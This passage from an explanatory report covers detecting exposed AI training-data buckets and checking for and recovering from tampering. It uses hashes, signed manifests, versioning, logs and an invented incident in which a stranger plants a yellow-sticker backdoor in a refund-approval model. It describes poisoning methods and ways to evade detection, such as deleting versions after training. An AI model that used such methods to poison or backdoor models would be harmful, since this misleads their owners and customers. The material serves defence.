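The evidence is strongest for AWS's analysis of bucket policies. AWS says that S3 denies all public requests to any bucket its tool doesn't flag as public, based on a mathematical proof about the policy language. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) report in *Block Public Access* that AWS analyses millions of policies a day this way. But this research comes from Amazon's own staff, and while it shows that the tool can analyse real policies quickly, it doesn't measure how often customers act on the results.

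Public evidence on products that link buckets to models is mainly documentation, which describes what a product looks for but not how much it finds. A fair test would set up accounts with known faults, including a public policy, a grant to an unfamiliar account and a leaked SAS link, on storage that feeds real training jobs. Some of the jobs should run outside the cloud's managed training services, since an inventory is most likely to miss those. The testers would then count the faults each product found and the false alarms it raised.

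Detection alone may not be enough to close exposed storage. Microsoft dismissed a correct warning about the SAS link in its public repository. A rule against long-lived links with full access would have closed that storage without anyone having to judge the alert correctly. Tenable's survey hints at the same problem, because the 5 per cent of Bedrock users with an overly permissive training bucket were organisations whose accounts Tenable's products had scanned. Some may have fixed the fault soon after the scan, so the figure doesn't show that they ignored a warning.

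## Checking for tampering and recovering

Closing a bucket stops further writes, but the owner still has to find out whether a stranger changed the data while it was open and whether any model trained on the changes. The best evidence comes from a signed list of the dataset's files, earlier copies of those files and logs of individual writes, all of which the owner has to set up before the exposure. Without them, every model trained on the data since the exposure began may be suspect.

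### How a hash check works

Files with the same contents have the same cryptographic hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest as a list of file paths, each with its file's hash. To check a dataset, the owner recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

Suppose a dataset has three label files, each containing only a three-letter word. The table shows the first eight of the 64 characters in each file's hash, computed with SHA-256, a common hash function.

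| File | Contents in the manifest | Hash in the manifest | Contents now | Hash now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001.txt | cat | 77af778b | cat | 77af778b |
| 002.txt | dog | cd6357ef | cat | 77af778b |
| 003.txt | cat | 77af778b | File missing | None |
| 004.txt | Not listed | None | dog | cd6357ef |

The check passes 001.txt and shows that someone has changed 002.txt and deleted 003.txt. It finds 004.txt only if the program also looks for files that aren't in the manifest.

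A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the owner made the manifest, but not that it was correct then. If a stranger had changed a "dog" label to "cat" the day before, the altered file would pass every later hash check. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency and its partners, similarly warns that a hash can't reveal changes made to downloaded data before its publisher released it.

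Staff correct labels and add files, so a mismatch with the manifest doesn't prove an attack. A stranger could also alter a file for one training run and then restore it, and a later check would miss the change. The safest time to check is therefore just before training, on the copy that the job will use. If the job fetches files from the bucket while it runs, a stranger could still replace one after the check. The owner should also save the manifest from each run so that they can later establish exactly what a model trained on.

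### Keeping the manifest out of a stranger's reach

Anyone can use a digital signature to check whether a stranger has rewritten a manifest stored in the bucket. The owner signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the stranger can't produce a valid signature for an altered manifest. But they could delete the manifest, or put back an older signed one along with the files it lists, so the owner should keep a dated copy in a separate account.

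OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, describes a format in which one signature covers a whole manifest, which can include datasets as well as model files. The format seems more established for models so far. NVIDIA and Google have built it into their model-sharing sites, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), while Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes datasets as a later extension. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes another option, putting a dataset's hash in the kind of signed record that news organisations attach to photographs.

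The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend digitally signing the original data and having each person who changes it sign the new version. They also recommend recording changes in a ledger that people can add to but not edit. An engineer who finds an altered label can then check whether a colleague signed the change. An unsigned change is suspicious regardless of its content.

### Earlier copies and write-once storage

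A manifest can show that a file has changed but can't bring back the old contents. With versioning enabled, S3 keeps each earlier copy with its date, so an engineer can compare the copies, restore the right one and reconstruct the dataset as it was on the day of a training run.

Someone with permission to delete versions can defeat this by uploading a poisoned file, waiting for a training run and then permanently deleting that version. The original would become the current version again, with its old date, and the bucket would hold no sign of the change.

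Write-once retention, which S3 calls Object Lock, stops people from deleting or altering a protected version before a set date. In its strictest mode, even the account's administrators can't remove the protection early. But anyone with upload permission can still add a newer version under the same name, and training jobs normally read the newest one. Object Lock therefore preserves a clean copy for recovery, but the next training run may still read a tampered version.

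### Logs that owners have to switch on

By default, AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records changes to a bucket's settings but not who reads or writes individual files. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises owners to turn on file-level logging for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data, though *Logging data events*, also from AWS, says this costs extra and can produce a large volume of records. A company can limit the volume by logging only writes, as a benchmark item in Tenable's *Ensure that object-level logging for write events is enabled for S3 buckets* recommends.

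A CloudTrail entry for an upload includes the time, file name, requester and network address, but not the file's contents. According to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*, CloudTrail adds an entry for each file deleted in a bulk deletion, so the owner can identify exactly which files are missing.

These entries are easy to overlook because, AWS warns, they never appear in Event history, the list of recent activity in the web console. An engineer has to query the stored logs. Someone who searches only Event history will find no uploads and could wrongly conclude that nobody changed the data. If the stranger used a leaked key, even the stored logs will show the writes under the name of the employee or job that owns the key.

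### Alerts on unusual changes

Some security products monitor logs and warn the owner about unusual changes to a dataset. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI dataset modification* describes an alert that uses audit logs from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The alert has a 30-day training period, in which the software presumably learns who normally changes the data. The company advises investigators to examine the changed dataset, determine which models it affected and look for other odd activity by the same identity. Its *Suspicious AI Dataset Label Modification* describes a narrower alert for label changes by someone who doesn't usually work with labels.

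Palo Alto Networks rates its alert for dataset changes as Low in severity, or Informational if the change comes from an internal network address. A low rating is reasonable because staff often change datasets for legitimate reasons, but a security team that reads only alerts rated Medium or above would miss a malicious change. An intruder working through an employee's computer could trigger only the Informational alert. In June, Palo Alto Networks (2026) added a Medium-severity alert for suspicious first-time downloads of AI datasets, so the possible theft of a dataset can rank above its possible poisoning.

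The alert also depends on the logs, which may have no record of a replaced S3 file if the owner hasn't turned on file-level logging. The alert's description refers to changes by a "cloud identity", which may leave out anonymous uploads.

Tenable's *Runtime Data Manipulation* lists changes to a Bedrock model's training data as a possible attack path. A finding of this kind means someone could change the data, but it isn't evidence that anyone has.

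### An invented incident with good records

The following incident is invented. The retailer has a second model that examines photos of returned goods and automatically approves a refund if the goods look damaged. Its fine-tuning dataset has 20,000 photos and 20,000 label files, each containing the word "damaged" or "intact". Versioning and file-level logging are on.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
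| 27 February | The retailer signs a manifest of all 40,000 files |
| 2 March | An engineer attaches a policy that lets anyone upload to the bucket |
| 20 March | The retailer trains a model on the data |
| 18 May | The retailer trains another model, which replaces the March model |
| 3 June | A security engineer discovers the policy |

**Preserving evidence.** The engineer blocks public access, pauses training and saves the policy, the logs and a list of every file version with its date. They also suspend any rules that automatically delete old versions or logs. They don't tidy or move the dataset yet, because copying a file gives the copy a new date. They keep both models and any training data still on the machines that trained them.

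**Determining the window of exposure.** The engineer finds the policy change in the retailer's CloudTrail logs, dated 2 March, 93 days earlier. CloudTrail's event history goes back only 90 days, but the retailer stores its logs for a year. The engineer also checks whether an ACL or a leaked key could have exposed the bucket before then, and finds nothing.

The bucket now holds 40,190 files. The engineer compares them with the February manifest, then uses the logs to find out who made each change.

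| Result | Files | Changed by staff or the labelling firm | Changed by a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same contents | 39,810 | 0 | 0 |
| Different contents | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Missing | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Not in the manifest | 230 | 200 | 30 |

All 90 of the stranger's uploads came on 14 April. Sixty changed a label from "intact" to "damaged", each for a photo of goods with a yellow clearance sticker. The other 30 added 15 more photos of such goods, each with a label file that reads "damaged". The logs show no other outside writes, so nobody altered a file and later restored it. The engineer also asks the staff and the labelling firm to confirm their own changes, in case someone used a stolen key.

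**Deciding which models are suspect.** The retailer trained the March model before the stranger changed anything, so it is safe from this attack even though the bucket was already open. The retailer trained the May model on all 90 files, so it may have learned to approve refunds for anything with a yellow sticker. Any model the retailer has since built from the May model is also suspect.

The retailer can return to the March model the same day, losing two months of improvements. It can then remove the stranger's changes, keep the legitimate ones and train a new model on the remaining 40,160 files. It should start from the original ready-made model, because training the May model further on clean data might not remove a backdoor. Using the May model while testing it would make sense only if staff approved every refund themselves. The retailer should also review the refunds that the May model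 approved between 18 May and 3 June, since replacing the model doesn't undo them.

### The same incident without records

Now suppose the retailer has no manifest, versioning or file-level logs, and never stored its CloudTrail records. Event history no longer shows the policy change of 2 March. Unless the engineer can date the change another way, such as from the history of a setup script, the bucket may have been open since the retailer created it.

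The engineer can still check the upload dates. S3 records when someone uploaded the current copy of each file, and the uploader can't backdate it. She finds 380 files dated between March and June, which are the 150 changed files and the 230 new ones. If the retailer can show that the bucket was closed before March, the other 39,810 are clean. Nothing remains to show that 40 files were deleted.

An employee could look at all 380 files in a day. The labelling firm may have copies of the labels it delivered, which would account for many of the files. The employee might then notice the pattern of yellow stickers, but could also mistake it for a batch of ordinary corrections.

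Even so, the retailer can't rule out tampering in the March model. Each file's date shows only its latest upload, so one of the 380 files could have held something different on 20 March. If nobody knows when the bucket became publicly writable, earlier models are suspect as well, and the retailer can't safely roll back to any of them.

The best choice is probably to let staff approve refunds for a while, export the photos and labels again from the returns system, check them and retrain. If the bucket held the only copy, the retailer would have to review the 380 files and leave out any that nobody could account for. Leaving out a few hundred files does little harm to a model trained on 40,000.

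A hasty repair would have made the stranger's files harder to find. If the engineer had copied everything to a new bucket and deleted the old one, all 40,190 files would have June dates, and somebody would have to check the whole dataset or a sample of it. A random sample of 1,000 files would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the stranger's 90, but a single wrong label looks much like an honest mistake.

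### Why testing can't clear a suspect model

A test can confirm that a model is poisoned, but a model that passes may still be poisoned, because ordinary tests miss a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

Testers can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion three-word phrases, and testing all of them on the retailer's customer-service model at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years. Tests on ordinary customer questions can put an upper bound on how often the model fails with ordinary customers, but an attacker would choose a phrase that they don't use.

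NIST (2025) cites a result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Shops often put clearance stickers on damaged stock, so a model trained on photos nobody had tampered with could still learn to link yellow stickers with damage. An engineer who finds that link in the May model can't tell from the model alone whether an attacker put it there.

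Records make testing much more useful. With the list of the stranger's 90 files, the engineer can show both models the same photos with and without a yellow sticker. If only the May model approves more refunds when the sticker is present, the attack probably worked. If neither does, the May model is less worrying, although it might have learned something else from the altered photos that the engineer hasn't thought of. NIST also describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples responsible, but it only works after somebody has noticed the behaviour.

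NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance usually come from changing conditions, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. This distinction may help detect crude sabotage but not a well-made backdoor.

An owner who has to keep using a model that may have been tampered with can limit what it can do. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that an attacker who controls the output can do less harm. For example, the retailer could cap automatic refunds at a small sum.

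### Costs for small and large datasets

The right response depends heavily on the cost of retraining. The table compares the retailer's photo dataset with a pretraining corpus for a very large language model. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. The other figures are rough calculations for illustration.

| | 40,000-file fine-tuning set | Pretraining corpus of 11 trillion tokens |
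|---|---|---|
| Size, at 2 MB per photo or 4 bytes per token | 40 GB | 44 TB |
| Time to hash everything at 1 GB per second | 40 seconds | 12 hours |
| Monthly cost of a spare copy at 2 cents per GB | $0.80 | $880 |
| Computing cost of retraining at $3 per processor-hour | About $70 | About $70 million |

The fine-tuning figure assumes training takes 24 processor-hours. The pretraining figure assumes six calculations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, on processors that perform 400 trillion calculations a second.

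For the small dataset, retraining takes less than a day of an engineer's time. If the retailer has a clean copy, it should retrain whenever it has real doubts about the data, without waiting for proof of tampering. It still needs to investigate to find out which past refunds to review.

The maker of the large model can't retrain as easily, and even a small share of altered data is a concern because a few hundred documents can create a simple backdoor at any model size tested. The company may be able to restart from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, but only if it recorded which data it had already used for training by then. Manifests and spare copies are therefore easy to justify for a large corpus, since a year of extra storage costs a tiny fraction of one repeated run. For text from the open web, however, a manifest covers only changes made after collection.

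### What official guidance asks for

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced guidance from NSA, CISA, FBI and their partners on 22 May. The guidance is mainly for defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its most specific instruction on tampering is to keep training data in a signed database and verify the database's certificate whenever a training run uses it. If the check fails, the owner should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

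The agencies also suggest adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues indicate that this would do little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

On 6 March 2026, NCSC-NZ published revised guidance backed by agencies from eight countries. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the main additions include quarantining and testing data before use and checking that models perform as expected. The guidance also calls for organisations to have an incident response plan for their AI supply chain. It says that attackers are already poisoning training data, but names no victims. The May 2025 document it links to as support describes poisoning methods but gives no details of any particular attack.

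NIST is working on more detailed instructions. In January, NIST (2026) published a draft outline of security controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, such as the retailer's photo model. It proposes that monitoring tools track interactions with all datasets used to develop a model, and that each automated job have access only to the data it needs. Possible additions include controls on file provenance and integrity, automatic responses to integrity violations, event logging, and checks on publicly accessible content. NIST had planned to publish a fuller draft by mid-2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October, still describes the controls as under development.

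A separate NIST draft that covers recovery, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), adapts NIST's general security framework to AI. KPMG reports that the draft calls for incident plans with AI-specific steps, such as analysing model logs and restoring validated versions of a model. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft also calls for protected and regularly tested backups of critical AI assets. A retailer that followed this advice would have had a clean dataset and a trustworthy older model to restore.

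None of this guidance is generally binding on private companies, though a customer can require it by contract. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. The rules for these systems take effect in stages. A model that approves refunds for returned goods would normally fall outside the high-risk class.
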